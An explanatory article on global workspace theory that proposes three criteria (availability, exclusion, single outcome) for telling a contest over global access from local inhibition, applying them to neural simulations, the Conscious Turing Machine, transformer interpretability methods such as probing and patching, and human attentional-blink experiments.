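# Competition for Global Access and Local Inhibition in Neural Networks: How to Tell Them Apart

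## Competition in the global workspace and computation in a transformer

Competition between signals is a common form of computation in both brains and artificial neural networks. Two groups of units inhibit each other, the more strongly driven group silences the other, and later stages receive one signal instead of two. In *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*, the psychologist Baars (1988) proposed global workspace theory, in which the winner of one competition in the brain becomes available to the system as a whole, so that a person can talk about it, remember it, reason from it and act on it. Most competitions in a nervous system have no such result, but the two kinds are hard to tell apart because the suppression can look much the same in both. The same difficulty now arises for transformers, the networks behind current language models, in which researchers have begun to look for something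 like a workspace.

A computer simulation of the Stroop task contains both cases. In this task a person sees a colour word in ink of another colour, such as the word GREEN in red ink, and has to name either the word or the ink. Reading the word is easy, but naming the ink takes effort because the habit of reading interferes. Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998), in *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*, built a network with four input units for colour words, four for ink colours and four output units for the names to be spoken. Each input unit connected directly to the unit for its name, and the connections from words were stronger because people read words more often than they name colours. When the task was to read the word, the unit for the word's name became active faster and more strongly than the unit for the ink's name, and quickly suppressed it through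 lateral inhibition (inhibition between units of the same kind). The network also had widely connected "workspace" units, but the reading task did not need them.

The task then changed to naming the ink color. At first the network kept naming the word, and this series of errors raised a vigilance signal. Varying patterns of workspace units switched on, and after searching for about 30 trials the network settled on a pattern that gave correct answers. That pattern amplified the ink units and suppressed the word units through inhibitory cells, so the losing units were again inhibited.

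Inhibition therefore cannot show that a competition involves the workspace, since it helped decide both tasks. It came from a rival unit in the same small circuit in the reading task and from a pattern held across the workspace in the ink task. The simulation makes this difference easy to see, but it is not evidence that the same difference exists in brains, because its designers built the workspace into it. It also has only one kind of output, a colour name, so it does not test whether the content that wins becomes available to many different processes.

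### Processors, limited capacity and broadcast

Baars took the idea of a workspace from computer science. Hearsay, a 1970s speech recognition program that could recognise almost 1,000 words, had separate specialists that cooperated and competed through a shared memory, or "blackboard", to settle on the best description of a sound. Its developers then found a better algorithm for the acoustic specialist, which could now do alone what had required help from syntax and semantics. They built a successor, Harpy, without the shared architecture. Baars sees a parallel in human skills, where a new task needs many specialists working together and a practised task can pass to a single specialist.

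Baars pictures the brain as a large committee of experts in an auditorium with one blackboard. The experts stand for specialised processors, each fast and reliable at a narrow job such as parsing syntax or recognising faces. No chairman assigns the work. The experts compete, or form coalitions, to get a message onto the board, which cannot hold all the messages at once, and everyone present can see what is on it. Baars adds that the broadcast informs those processors "that can understand the message". An expert on grammar may have no use for a message about colour, but nobody can know in advance which experts a message will help, so it is shown to all of them.

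The small size of the board is meant to explain why two demanding tasks done together degrade each other, and why people who glance at a set of unrelated objects can judge their number only up to about four to six. Unconscious processors, by contrast, work in parallel and may contradict one another. Baars cites evidence that when someone hears an ambiguous word and is conscious of one meaning, the nervous system also represents the other. So a content that loses the competition need not disappear. *How conscious experience and working memory interact* (Baars and Franklin, 2003) makes this explicit in IDA, a software agent that assigned sailors to new posts. Coalitions of small programs in IDA compete for the broadcast, and the contents of the losing coalitions stay in a buffer, where they can still affect how the agent later interprets ambiguous input.

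Dehaene and colleagues turned the psychological scheme into a hypothesis about neurons. They distinguish two "computational spaces". The first consists of the specialised processors, whose connections are local or medium-range. The second, the global workspace, consists of neurons with long axons that link distant cortical areas in both directions. These neurons are spread over many areas, with a high share in parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex, and they connect processors for perception, movement (including speech), long-term memory, evaluation and attention. A processor can hold several representations at once, but the workspace can hold only one, and while that one is active, inhibition suppresses the other workspace neurons. In *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*, Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues (2020) call the sudden onset of this state "ignition".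 Dehaene (2026), lecturing at the Collège de France, still describes a workspace to which only one coalition of processors sends its outputs at any moment.

Dehaene and Naccache (2001) propose in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness* that a content enters the global workspace without being copied to a separate place for inspection. In their account, workspace neurons amplify the processor that already carries the content, and signals from that processor help keep the workspace neurons active. This loop needs connections in both directions and, by their estimate, takes at least about a tenth of a second.

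They illustrate the point with a toy network, a chain of processors in which each stage passes activity to the next and one stage also forms a loop with a distant workspace. A short burst of input travels down the whole chain and dies away, producing only a weak response in the workspace. A slightly longer input sets off the loop, and both the stage and the workspace stay active. A signal can thus pass through many stages, which might stand for the meaning of a word or the preparation of a movement, without gaining global access (the state in which many different processes can use a content).

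### Access and experience

Global workspace theory is primarily a theory of access. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, distinguished phenomenal consciousness, which is experience, or what it is like to be in a state, from access-consciousness, which is the availability of a content for reasoning and for the rational guidance of speech and action. Stoljar, in *In Praise of Poise*, points out how much Block's definition depends on the word "poised". An access-conscious content is poised for use as a premise and for the control of action and speech. Being poised is a disposition, which can go unexercised. If we only observe what a system does with a content, we may therefore underestimate what it could do with it, which is a good reason to test for access by intervening.

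Researchers dispute whether global access is enough for experience. Dehaene and Naccache postulate that global availability is what people experience as a conscious state. Schwitzgebel, in *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, doubts that anyone has established this and gives possible counterexamples in both directions. People may constantly have a faint experience of their feet in their shoes, although such unattended sensations have little influence on the rest of the mind. Conversely, the wish to impress colleagues may shape everything a speaker does during a talk without being present in experience from moment to moment. Neither case is decisive. For instance, checking for the feeling in one's feet may produce it. But even if the theory held for every human being, Schwitzgebel argues, extending it to systems built differently would require a further argument.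 Demonstrating global access in a language model would therefore not settle whether the model has experiences.

Theorists also disagree about whether access comes in degrees. Dehaene treats entry into the workspace as all or nothing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett compared it to fame, which comes in degrees, so a content might influence some processes and not others. Schwitzgebel mentions a visual illusion in which people report that one of two equal objects looks smaller, yet open their fingers equally wide when they reach for either, so the size that guides their reports differs from the one that guides their hands. Defenders of all-or-nothing entry can call such cases exceptions, or suppose that processors sometimes communicate without the workspace. Any test has to allow for partial access or rule it out, so it matters how common these cases are.

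### How a transformer computes

A transformer in a language model takes a text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of it. The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For each token in the text the network holds a vector, a list of numbers that may run into the thousands. The vector begins as a learned code for the token and then passes through a stack of layers. In the standard design each layer adds to the vector and does not replace it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at token position $t$ after layer $\ell$, then

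$$h_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell-1,t} + a_{\ell,t} + m_{\ell,t}$$

where $a_{\ell,t}$ is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and $m_{\ell,t}$ that of its MLP.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, and the weights sum to one. "Attention" here means only this weighting. The head adds up information from these positions in proportion to the weights and writes the result into the residual stream at the current position. In "Ana lost her keys because she", a head at "she" might put most of its weight on "Ana" and bring over information about her. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by another matrix. This lets it respond to combinations of features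 and add new ones.

After the last layer the network converts the vector at the final position into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores, the logits $z_i$, become probabilities through the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The resulting list of probabilities is the output distribution. A program selects a token from it, appends the token to the text and runs the network again.

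Softmax itself creates competition between tokens, because their probabilities must sum to 1. If two tokens have equal logits and the rest of the vocabulary is ignored, each has a probability of 50 per cent. Raising the first logit by 2 raises the first token's probability to about 88 per cent and lowers the second's to about 12 per cent, even though the second logit is unchanged. A falling probability is therefore weak evidence that one content has inhibited another inside the network, and no evidence that the network can no longer use the losing content for something else. The difference between the two logits is a safer measure, because it changes only when one of them changes.

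Information in a transformer moves up from lower to higher layers at the same position, and attention heads carry it forward from earlier to later positions. Higher layers cannot send their results back to lower ones during the calculation. Those results reach the lower layers only through the selected token, which is added to the text as new input.

The residual stream resembles Baars's blackboard in that every layer reads from it and adds to it. But Baars's blackboard has little room, and messages compete for the space, whereas the residual stream can carry many contents at once, such as a token's identity, its grammatical role and the topic of the text. If presence in the residual stream counted as global access, nearly everything a transformer represents would have it, and the term would no longer distinguish some representations from others. This is one reason for interest in Anthropic's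 narrower proposal of July 2026 that a small part of the activations, the J-space, acts as a workspace.

A second difference is that a single pass through a transformer has no path back from later layers to earlier ones, so it looks more like the chain in Dehaene and Naccache's toy network than like the loop. This might rule out a workspace from the start on the neuronal version of the theory, which requires activity to circulate. Baars, however, defined the workspace by what it does, and he wanted to include systems that behave in the same way with different "hardware". On his definition the question remains open, and answering it requires finding out what the rest of the network can do with a given content.

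### Probing, ablation and patching

Suppose a language model is partway through a Spanish text and about to produce the next word. "Spanish" and "French" are two candidate contents, meaning represented contents that could win the competition over the language of the text. A consumer is a later process that can take the winning content as input and act on it. A readout is a measured output that shows what one consumer did with that content, such as the next word. Researchers can study such a case with three methods, which support different conclusions.

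Probing tests whether a model's activations carry a particular kind of information, such as the language of a sentence. A researcher might run the model on 1,000 sentences, half Spanish and half French, and record the residual stream at the last token of each sentence after a chosen layer. She then trains a probe, a small classifier, to tell the two languages apart on 800 of these vectors and tests it on the other 200. Guessing would be right half the time, so if the probe is right nearly every time, the vectors carry information about the language. The model may not use that information, though, since the probe may pick up some by-product of spelling that no later layer responds to. A probe can also fail when the information is present, because a simple classifier can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form.

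Ablation tests whether a component, or a direction in the residual stream, is necessary by removing it and letting the remaining layers run. Suppose the probe has found a direction along which Spanish and French texts differ. If a researcher deletes this direction and the model no longer keeps to Spanish but still writes sensible sentences, the direction was necessary for keeping to the language, at least on the texts she tried. If the sentences become incoherent, the deletion probably did more general damage. No change is the most ambiguous result, because another part of the network may carry the same information and compensate for the loss.

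Patching tests for control. The researcher replaces part of the activations in one run with values from another run, or with values of her own choosing, and observes what happens to the output. Let $x$ be the Spanish text "El perro duerme en la" and $x'$ its French counterpart "Le chien dort dans la". The simplest patch replaces the whole vector $h_{\ell,t}(x)$ by $h_{\ell,t}(x')$, but this also brings over everything else that the French run represents at that point. A narrower patch changes only the component along one direction $u$, a vector of length one:

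$$\tilde{h}_{\ell,t}(x) = h_{\ell,t}(x) + \left(c - u \cdot h_{\ell,t}(x)\right)u$$

Here $u \cdot h_{\ell,t}(x)$ is the component along $u$ in the Spanish run, and $c$ is the value that replaces it. Setting $c = u \cdot h_{\ell,t}(x')$ inserts the French value. Ablating the direction is the special case $c = 0$, which deletes the component. Researchers often prefer to set $c$ to an average over many texts, because the network may never produce a component of zero by itself. The later layers then compute from $\tilde{h}_{\ell,t}(x)$ as usual.

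To measure the effect, one can compare the logit of a French continuation, "maison", with that of a Spanish one, "casa", before and after the patch:

$$E = \left(z_{\text{maison}} - z_{\text{casa}}\right)_{\text{patched}} - \left(z_{\text{maison}} - z_{\text{casa}}\right)_{\text{original}}$$

A large positive $E$ means that the patched value pushes this output towards French. If the model now writes "maison", the value controls the choice of the next word in this example, but it may control little else. A patch at the last position doesn't change the earlier positions, so attention heads at later positions can still collect "Spanish" from them. If we ask the same patched model which language the text is in, it might well answer "Spanish" even after continuing the text in French.

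## Three criteria for a contest over global access

A patch that changes the language a model writes in, but not its answer to a question about the language, affects one consumer but not another. To show that a contest settled the choice between "Spanish" and "French" for the whole system, a researcher has to examine several consumers, check whether the loser still affects them, and check that they all depend on the same decision.

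The two candidate contents are $a$ and $b$, and the consumers are $C_1$ to $C_n$. The shared variable $W$ is the part of the system that supposedly carries the winner to the consumers, such as a firing pattern or a direction in the residual stream. It takes the value $a$ or $b$. $Y_i$ is the readout of consumer $C_i$, and $\mathrm{do}(W=b)$ means an experimenter sets $W$ to $b$, as in patching, instead of waiting for $b$ to win.

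For example, let $a$ be the number 3 and $b$ the number 5. $C_1$ doubles the number it receives, $C_2$ adds one to it and $C_3$ squares it. Each candidate also has a strength, and the stronger candidate wins, regardless of which number is larger. If 3 wins, the readouts are 6, 4 and 9. If 5 wins, they are 10, 6 and 25.

The *availability criterion* is that setting $W$ to $b$ gives every relevant consumer the output proper to $b$:

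$$Y_i\big(\mathrm{do}(W=b)\big) = f_i(b) \quad \text{for every relevant } i$$

Here $f_i(b)$ is the output that $C_i$ produces when it receives $b$ directly and everything else stays the same. A consumer is relevant if it can take both contents as input and responds to them differently. If 3 has won and the experimenter overwrites $W$ with 5, the readouts must become 10, 6 and 25. A change in $C_2$ from 4 to 17 would not be enough, because the intervention would have disturbed $C_2$ without giving it the number 5.

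The *exclusion criterion* is that, as long as $W$ stays fixed, changing the loser changes no consumer's output. If $x_b$ is the losing signal at its source, before the contest, then

$$Y_i\big(\mathrm{do}(W=a,\; x_b=v)\big) = Y_i\big(\mathrm{do}(W=a,\; x_b=v')\big)$$

for every relevant $i$ and any two values $v$ and $v'$. The experimenter has to fix $W$ because a strengthened loser might otherwise win, and the outputs would then change for an ordinary reason. The loser need not vanish. The unconscious meaning of an ambiguous word can remain active in a language processor without violating exclusion, provided that none of the consumers under study uses it. The criterion does need a time limit, though. In a system like IDA, which keeps losing contents in a buffer, exclusion might hold during one broadcast and fail over a longer period. An "episode" here means one contest together with the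 responses that depend on its result.

The *single-outcome criterion* is that one value of $W$ explains all the consumers in an episode. With the input and the tasks fixed,

$$Y_i = g_i(W) \quad \text{for all } i, \text{ with the same } W$$

where each $g_i$ is some fixed function. The readouts may be 6, 4 and 9 on one trial and 10, 6 and 25 on the next, but never 6, 6 and 9, which would mean that $C_2$ had worked with 5 while the others worked with 3. This has to hold even when the two candidates are equally strong, because almost any system looks unanimous when one candidate is far ahead. How strictly to read "all" and "once" is disputed. For now, both words have their literal meaning.

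### Where the criteria come from

Availability is the easiest of the three criteria to find in the literature. It is the main idea behind Baars's blackboard, and Schwitzgebel defines being in the workspace as being available in this way. For example, someone who recalls the name of the Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi can say it, type it, reason from it, picture the man, or use the name to decipher a handwritten note.

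Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, turned several theories of consciousness into a list of "indicator properties" for assessing AI systems. Four of these come from global workspace theory:

- GWT-1: several specialised systems (modules) that can work in parallel
- GWT-2: a workspace of limited capacity, which creates a bottleneck and needs a selective attention mechanism
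- GWT-3: global broadcast, meaning that information in the workspace is available to all modules
- GWT-4: attention that depends on the state of the system, so that the workspace can query modules in succession to perform complex tasks

The availability criterion corresponds to GWT-3 but is weaker. Butlin and colleagues take "all modules" to include the modules that process the system's inputs, so GWT-3 also requires information to flow back from the workspace to those modules. The availability criterion covers only the consumers on the researcher's list. A system that runs strictly forward, like a single pass through a transformer, could therefore meet the availability criterion without meeting GWT-3.

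The exclusion criterion comes from the idea of limited capacity. GWT-2 requires the workspace to hold less than the combined contents of the modules that feed it, so some contents must be selected over others. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, call this selection "uptake" and treat it as a separate step from broadcast. But a bottleneck does not guarantee that one particular content excludes another. If a hundred contents compete for five places, $a$ and $b$ may both get in. Even a workspace with a single place fails the criterion if the losing content can reach the consumers by another route.

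Two later texts come closer. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses to Anthropic's J-space study, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) expect one content's entry into the workspace to impede another's, because the workspace is a limited resource. *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* (Tait, Rode and Bensemann, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, gives six markers of a workspace. One is that candidates that lose the selection must not achieve "comparable global influence" during the same cycle. The word "comparable" allows losing candidates to keep a weak influence, which the exclusion criterion, read literally, rules out.

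The single-outcome criterion rarely appears as an explicit condition. Dehaene's neuronal version of the theory implies it, because ignition in that version is all-or-none and selects a single content. Butlin and colleagues did not include it among their four indicators in 2023, and they left open how to treat systems with several workspaces that serve overlapping sets of modules. In such a system, two consumers could receive different winners at the same moment.

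In July 2026, Butlin, Long, Derek Shiller and Dillon Plunkett restated the four workspace conditions in the commentaries on the J-space study. They also distinguished a "privileged stream" from a mere "privileged set". Both are groups of accessible representations, but the members of a stream are held together by something, such as shared mechanisms that control what enters and what effects it has. Each member of a mere set may have become accessible through its own mechanism. The single-outcome criterion similarly distinguishes a contest in which one mechanism selects the winner for all recipients from one in which several mechanisms select it separately and happen to agree.

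GWT-1 and GWT-4 have no counterpart among the three criteria. Butlin and colleagues illustrate GWT-4 with someone planning a dinner party, who looks in the fridge, recalls earlier meals and imagines how the guests will get on, all while keeping the goal in mind. That takes a long series of contests, each influenced by the last, whereas the criteria apply to one contest at a time. A system can meet all three criteria without having a full global workspace, and it can be very small. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) argues that two peripheral neurons connected to a small recurrent workspace already meet the functional criteria of global workspace theory. This is a good reason not to treat passing such tests as evidence of a mind.

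### Available and used

Access in Block's sense means being poised for use, so the availability criterion must test whether consumers could use a content, not just whether they do. At any moment most consumers are idle. Someone reading a Spanish text, for example, may never need to name its language but could do so at once.

Let $q_i = 1$ when $C_i$ has a task to perform and $q_i = 0$ when it has none. The system *uses* the content of $W$ on a given trial if at least one consumer has a task and its output depends on $W$. The content is *available* if every relevant consumer would give its correct output if its $q_i$ were 1. Suppose that $W$ is 3, only $C_1$ has a task, and it returns 6. The system has used the content, but if $C_2$ and $C_3$ also had tasks, they might return 4 and 9, or they might return nothing. The experimenter can test whether the content is available by returning the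 system to the same state and giving a different consumer its task each time. Giving all three tasks at once would be quicker, but the tasks could interfere with one another, and a consumer that failed for that reason would appear to have no access.

Asking the question may also create the access it was meant to detect. Dehaene and Naccache cite an example from Anthropic's study, in which the language model counts the characters in a line to help predict where the line will end. The count normally stays outside the J-space but enters when a task requires the model to work with it. A correct answer to a question about the count therefore wouldn't show that the count was in the J-space before anyone asked.

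Setting $W$ by intervention helps show where a consumer gets its output. If the experimenter sets $W$ to $b$ while the original source still carries $a$, a consumer that outputs $b$ has taken it from $W$, and one that outputs $a$ has probably taken it from the source. Without the intervention, both would give the same output.

Butlin and colleagues separate global broadcast into two stages, the selection of a content for the workspace and its uptake by the consumer modules, and ask which stage makes a state conscious. The availability criterion does not depend on the answer. It requires uptake only when a consumer module has a task that calls for the content.

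### Networks that fail one criterion each

Three variations on the number example show that a system can fail one criterion without failing another, so the three criteria are not redundant. In each variation, 3 is stronger than 5 and normally wins. The table gives the readouts of $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ in that order.

| Network | 3 wins | $W$ set to 5 | $W$ kept at 3, loser changed from 5 to 8 | Criterion that fails |
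|---|---|---|---|---|
| One contest, one broadcast | 6, 4, 9 | 10, 6, 25 | 6, 4, 9 | none |
| Both contents sent everywhere | 14, 12, 17 | 18, 14, 33 | 17, 15, 20 | exclusion |
| Gate in front of $C_3$ | 6, 4, 0 | 10, 6, 0 | 6, 4, 0 | availability |
| Three separate contests | 6, 4, 9 | 10, 6, 25 | 6, 4, 9 | single outcome |

When the network sends both contents everywhere, each consumer receives the winner through $W$ and also the two original numbers, which it adds to its result. With 3 as the winner, $C_1$ gives $2 \times 3 + (3 + 5) = 14$. Setting $W$ to 5 produces 18, 14 and 33, the outputs the consumers give whenever they receive 5 as the winner, so availability holds. One value of $W$ also explains all three readouts. But if the loser changes from 5 to 8 while $W$ stays at 3, every readout rises by 3.

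Both contents have global access despite this failure. The contest determines which number each consumer will double, increase or square, rather than which content gets access. Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, suggests that an AI system with enough capacity might make large amounts of information available to many subsystems and so not need a special workspace. In such a system, a researcher could find widespread global access and no contest over it.

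The gate in front of $C_3$ lets nothing through, so $C_3$ returns 0 whatever wins. Availability fails because $C_3$ could square a 5 if it received one, and is therefore a relevant consumer. The other two criteria hold, since the loser affects nothing and one value of $W$ still explains each readout, including the constant 0. An experimenter who measured only $C_1$ and $C_2$ would see a perfect broadcast. If the gate instead opens whenever $C_3$ has a task, a 0 measured without one would show only that $C_3$ wasn't using the content, so the test has to include the task.

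The last network has no common $W$. Each consumer has its own small contest between 3 and 5, and all three contests receive the same input. To set "$W$" to 5, the experimenter writes 5 into all three results at once, as a researcher might with a patch covering a large part of a transformer. The readouts in the table are then identical to those of the network with one broadcast, so neither the availability test nor the exclusion test can distinguish the two networks.

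Watching more trials helps only slowly. Suppose that each contest has some noise of its own and that the input favours 3 strongly enough for each to pick 3 with a probability of 0.99. All three then agree with probability

$$0.99^3 + 0.01^3 \approx 0.970$$

so mixed readouts such as 6, 6 and 9 turn up on about 3 trials in 100. In a run of 50 trials there is a 22 per cent chance of seeing none at all.

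Balancing the input exposes the separate contests. If the experimenter makes 3 and 5 equally strong, each contest picks 3 half the time, and the probability of full agreement falls to

$$0.5^3 + 0.5^3 = 0.25$$

With separate contests, three trials in four now give mixed readouts. With one contest and one broadcast, the winner also becomes unpredictable, but the readouts are always either 6, 4 and 9 or 10, 6 and 25. Five balanced trials would usually be enough to tell the two cases apart, since separate contests would agree on all five only about once in a thousand attempts.

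The balancing test can mislead if separate contests also share noise. A random fluctuation in the input could tip all three the same way, so they would agree even when the candidates are equally strong on average. To check for this, the experimenter can push only one of the contests towards 5. If the contests are separate, the readouts become 10, 4 and 9, whereas a push to a single common contest changes all three. This second test requires knowing where the contest takes place, because altering only the copy of the winner that $C_1$ receives would also produce 10, 4 and 9 in a genuine broadcast. Balancing the input doesn't require this knowledge, so it is the better test to start with.

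### A tournament with one winner

In *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (2021), the computer scientists Manuel and Lenore Blum present their Conscious Turing Machine (CTM), a mathematical model in which a contest comes close to meeting all three criteria by construction. The model formalizes Baars's picture of a theatre, in which many unconscious processors watch a small stage. In the CTM, the stage is a short-term memory that holds one item.

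The items are called chunks. According to *Digging into CTM's consciousness* (2025), a chunk contains the address of the processor that made it, the time, the information itself (its "gist") and three numbers used in the competition, called weight, intensity and mood. At time $t$ every processor submits a chunk to a knockout tournament shaped like a binary tree. Two chunks meet at each branching point, and one advances, partly by chance. If the tree has $h$ levels, one chunk reaches short-term memory at time $t+h$, and every processor receives it at $t+h+1$. Blum and Blum (2024), in *AI Consciousness is Inevitable*, use a tree of 24 levels, which has room for $2^{24}$ processors, or almost 17 million.

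The CTM meets the single-outcome criterion because it runs one tournament for all processors. Chance affects which chunk wins, but every processor receives the same winner. If each processor ran the same chunks through its own private tree, the CTM would become the network of separate contests, and processors would receive different winners when matches were close. Because processors keep producing chunks, several tournaments can be under way at different levels of the tree, so an episode has to be one particular tournament, followed from submission to broadcast. Otherwise, a researcher might compare one processor's response to the latest broadcast with another's response to the previous one and wrongly conclude that the processors disagreed.

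The CTM meets the availability criterion for delivery, since every processor receives the winner. Whether each processor then produces its appropriate output depends on whether it can interpret the winner's gist. The CTM has an expressive inner language, Brainish, to make gists easier to interpret.

Exclusion holds only in part in the CTM. Losing chunks drop out of the tournament, but *Digging into CTM's consciousness* describes links through which processors pass chunks to one another directly, without the broadcast. Suppose a chunk about a smell loses to a chunk about a sound. If the processor that made the smell chunk has a link to a memory processor, changing the smell could change what the memory processor does, even while the sound stays in short-term memory. Exclusion would then fail for the memory processor, though it would still hold for the unlinked processors. With enough links,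 the CTM would come to resemble the network that sends both contents everywhere.

According to *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness* (Blum and Blum, 2020), every processor in the CTM can compete, but many processors in humans cannot. A signal's failure to reach a person's other processors therefore doesn't show that it lost a contest, since it may never have been a candidate.

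### Inhibition between specialists and in the workspace

The CTM settles its contests without inhibition, whereas the simulation in *A computational model of a global neuronal workspace with stochastic connections* (Connor and Shanahan, 2010) settles its own with inhibition in two places. Its workspace has 1,600 spiking neurons, 1,280 excitatory and 320 inhibitory. The excitatory neurons form about 256 separate loops of roughly five neurons each, and every loop has members in distant parts of the workspace. Once a loop starts firing, it can keep itself going for a while, and the groups of neurons attached to different parts of the workspace can all detect it. A content is a pattern of about 37 loops firing together.

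Three such groups of 2,048 neurons each, called specialists, are attached to the workspace. The first was trained to respond to pattern A with pattern B, the second to B with C, and the third to B with D. A run begins when the experimenters inject A into the workspace. The first specialist responds with B, the workspace broadcasts it, and the other two then compete to replace it with C or D.

Some of the inhibition acts directly between these two competitors. When the output neurons of one become active, they drive inhibitory cells that dampen all of the other. The rest of the inhibition acts inside the workspace, where inhibitory neurons respond to total activity and suppress loops at random, regardless of which pattern they belong to. A pattern can withstand this if a specialist is still driving it, while an older pattern without that input fades.

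While the two competing specialists are connected to the workspace, their mutual inhibition helps determine what the whole network receives. If those connections were cut, the specialists could still inhibit each other, but the same inhibition would be purely local, because they have no other connection through which the result could reach the rest of the network.

The contests were less clear-cut than the theory predicts. Connor and Shanahan first left out the specialists and injected one brief pulse for each of two patterns, the second 280 milliseconds after the first. A few hundred milliseconds later, activity was often split evenly between the two. Total activity stayed at about the level a single pattern could sustain, so the workspace had a limited capacity, but neither pattern excluded the other. In other runs, they pulsed each pattern every 10 milliseconds for 160 milliseconds. The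 second pattern then consistently won, and each pattern kept more than 27 of its loops active while its pulses lasted. In the full model with specialists, C won some trials and D others, even with the same strength settings, and traces of the loser usually remained.

The main evidence for availability in the model is its wiring, which carries any pattern to every part of the workspace. The trials test availability very little. Injecting A intervenes on the shared variable, but only one specialist had learned to respond to A and two to B. None took C or D as input, so no specialist could use the pattern that won the final contest. A fuller test would add several specialists trained on C and D, let C win, overwrite it with D, and check that all of them switch. These specialists could also test exclusion, which would fail if traces of a losing D triggered a response while C occupied the workspace.

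## What human experiments show about winners and losers

Baars devised global workspace theory to explain conscious access in humans, so if any contest meets the three criteria, a contest for a person's awareness should. Experimenters can rarely set the shared variable $W$ in a living human brain. They usually show people the same stimulus many times, under conditions in which people notice it on some trials and miss it on others, and compare the two sets. These comparisons show in fair detail what happens to losing contents. They provide less evidence about availability and the single outcome, because most experiments record only one or two responses per trial.

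### The attentional blink

People who look for two targets in a rapid series of images often miss the second if it follows the first within about 400 milliseconds. Psychologists call this the attentional blink. Dehaene (2026) explains in *La temporalité du traitement conscient* that the blink can occur even when people perform no task on the first target, but they must see it. A first target too faint for them to see causes no blink. The second target therefore seems to lose to the conscious perception of the first, not just to an image shown shortly before it.

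In 2004 Claire Sergent and Stanislas Dehaene used the attentional blink to test whether visibility comes in degrees. Participants watched a stream of letter strings in which the first target was XOOX or OXXO and the second was a number word such as CINQ, French for "five". The word came between one and eight screens after the first target, and participants rated how visible it had been on a finely divided scale. During the blink, most ratings fell near the two ends of the scale and few fell in the middle.

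In 2005 Sergent, Sylvain Baillet and Dehaene recorded the brain's electrical activity during a similar task. Seen and missed words produced the same responses at 96 and 180 milliseconds. The responses diverged suddenly at around 270 milliseconds, and two later waves, peaking at 436 and 576 milliseconds, were close to all-or-none. But another wave, at about 350 milliseconds, appeared at all levels of visibility, so the brain was still processing the missed words after the responses diverged.

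A network of spiking neurons that Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux built in 2003 suggests how such a split could arise. The network reproduced the blink. As Maia and Cleeremans describe it in *Consciousness*, it has four stages, A to D. The two targets have separate areas at stages A and B but share the areas at C and D, the only stages where neurons for one target inhibit those for the other. Feedback keeps a target active for a short time, as in Dehaene and Naccache's toy network. A second target that arrives soon after the first activates its own areas at A and B but cannot establish itself in C and D, where the first is still active. The model predicted that the second target would either get through fully or fail, and the human ratings matched this prediction.

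But an all-or-none result doesn't show that the winner is globally available. Maia and Cleeremans attribute such results to the non-linear dynamics of lateral inhibition, which also drives competition in the models of attention and working memory they review. Two groups of cells in a single visual area could produce an equally sharp result if they inhibited each other strongly enough, as some accounts of binocular rivalry propose. Evidence for a workspace has to come from where the winning signal goes and what the person can do with it.

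A 2017 study by Sébastien Marti and Dehaene found signs of two different selections. Participants saw 12 images at a rate of nine per second and had to report the one inside a green frame. A decoder, a probe applied to brain recordings, could identify every image in the stream. The target image went through the same early processing as the others and was then amplified in two ways. One used activity patterns from about 170 milliseconds and was gradual, with several candidate images receiving some amplification. The other used patterns from about 370 milliseconds, was all-or-none, and matched what participants reported, including their errors. Both favour one image over others, but only the second looks like entry into a workspace.

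There is also evidence that the winning signal travels far. Mashour and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Sanchez and colleagues, who trained decoders to distinguish perceived from unperceived stimuli in vision, hearing and touch. The pattern after 200 milliseconds generalised across the senses and included activity in sensory areas for other senses, so visual areas carried information about whether a person had detected a sound. A broadcast should produce this pattern, but the result shows only that a signal reached those areas, not that they used it.

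### Bimodal responses with and without a report

A person can miss a faint stimulus even when no other stimulus is competing with it. In 2018, Bram van Vugt and colleagues recorded neurons in the visual and frontal cortex of monkeys trained to report faint visual stimuli with eye movements. Reported stimuli produced strong, sustained frontal activity, while unreported stimuli produced weaker frontal activity that soon decayed. The signal could fade at any of several stages between the visual and frontal cortex. Some missed stimuli therefore failed well before any competition in the higher areas, so a failure to report a stimulus isn't enough to show that it lost a competition.

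Reports also complicate the interpretation of these experiments, because choosing between "I saw it" and "I didn't" might itself create the two separate levels of brain activity. To test this, Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues played vowels in continuous noise to 20 people (*Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, 2021). In one session the listeners identified each vowel and rated how audible it was, and in the other they heard the same sounds while doing unrelated tasks.

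The analysis relied on how much brain activity varied from trial to trial. Suppose that a sound of a given loudness puts the brain into a high state on a proportion $p$ of trials and leaves it in a low state on the rest. If the two states differ by $\mu$ on average and activity within each state has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then the standard deviation over all trials is

$$\sqrt{\sigma^2 + p(1-p)\mu^2}$$

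With $\sigma = 1$ and $\mu = 4$, this is 1 when listeners always or never hear the sound and about 2.24 when they hear it half the time. Variability should therefore peak near the threshold of hearing. A response that simply grows with loudness has no such peak, even if its average rises steeply around the threshold.

The listeners' audibility ratings had this peak, and so did their brain activity from about 250 milliseconds onwards. A statistical comparison gave the two-state model a probability of over 95 per cent for most of the period from 250 to 700 milliseconds. When people reported hearing nothing, activity between 300 and 400 milliseconds did not grow with the loudness of the vowel, as the model predicted. If that late activity belongs to the workspace, losing signals had little effect on it.

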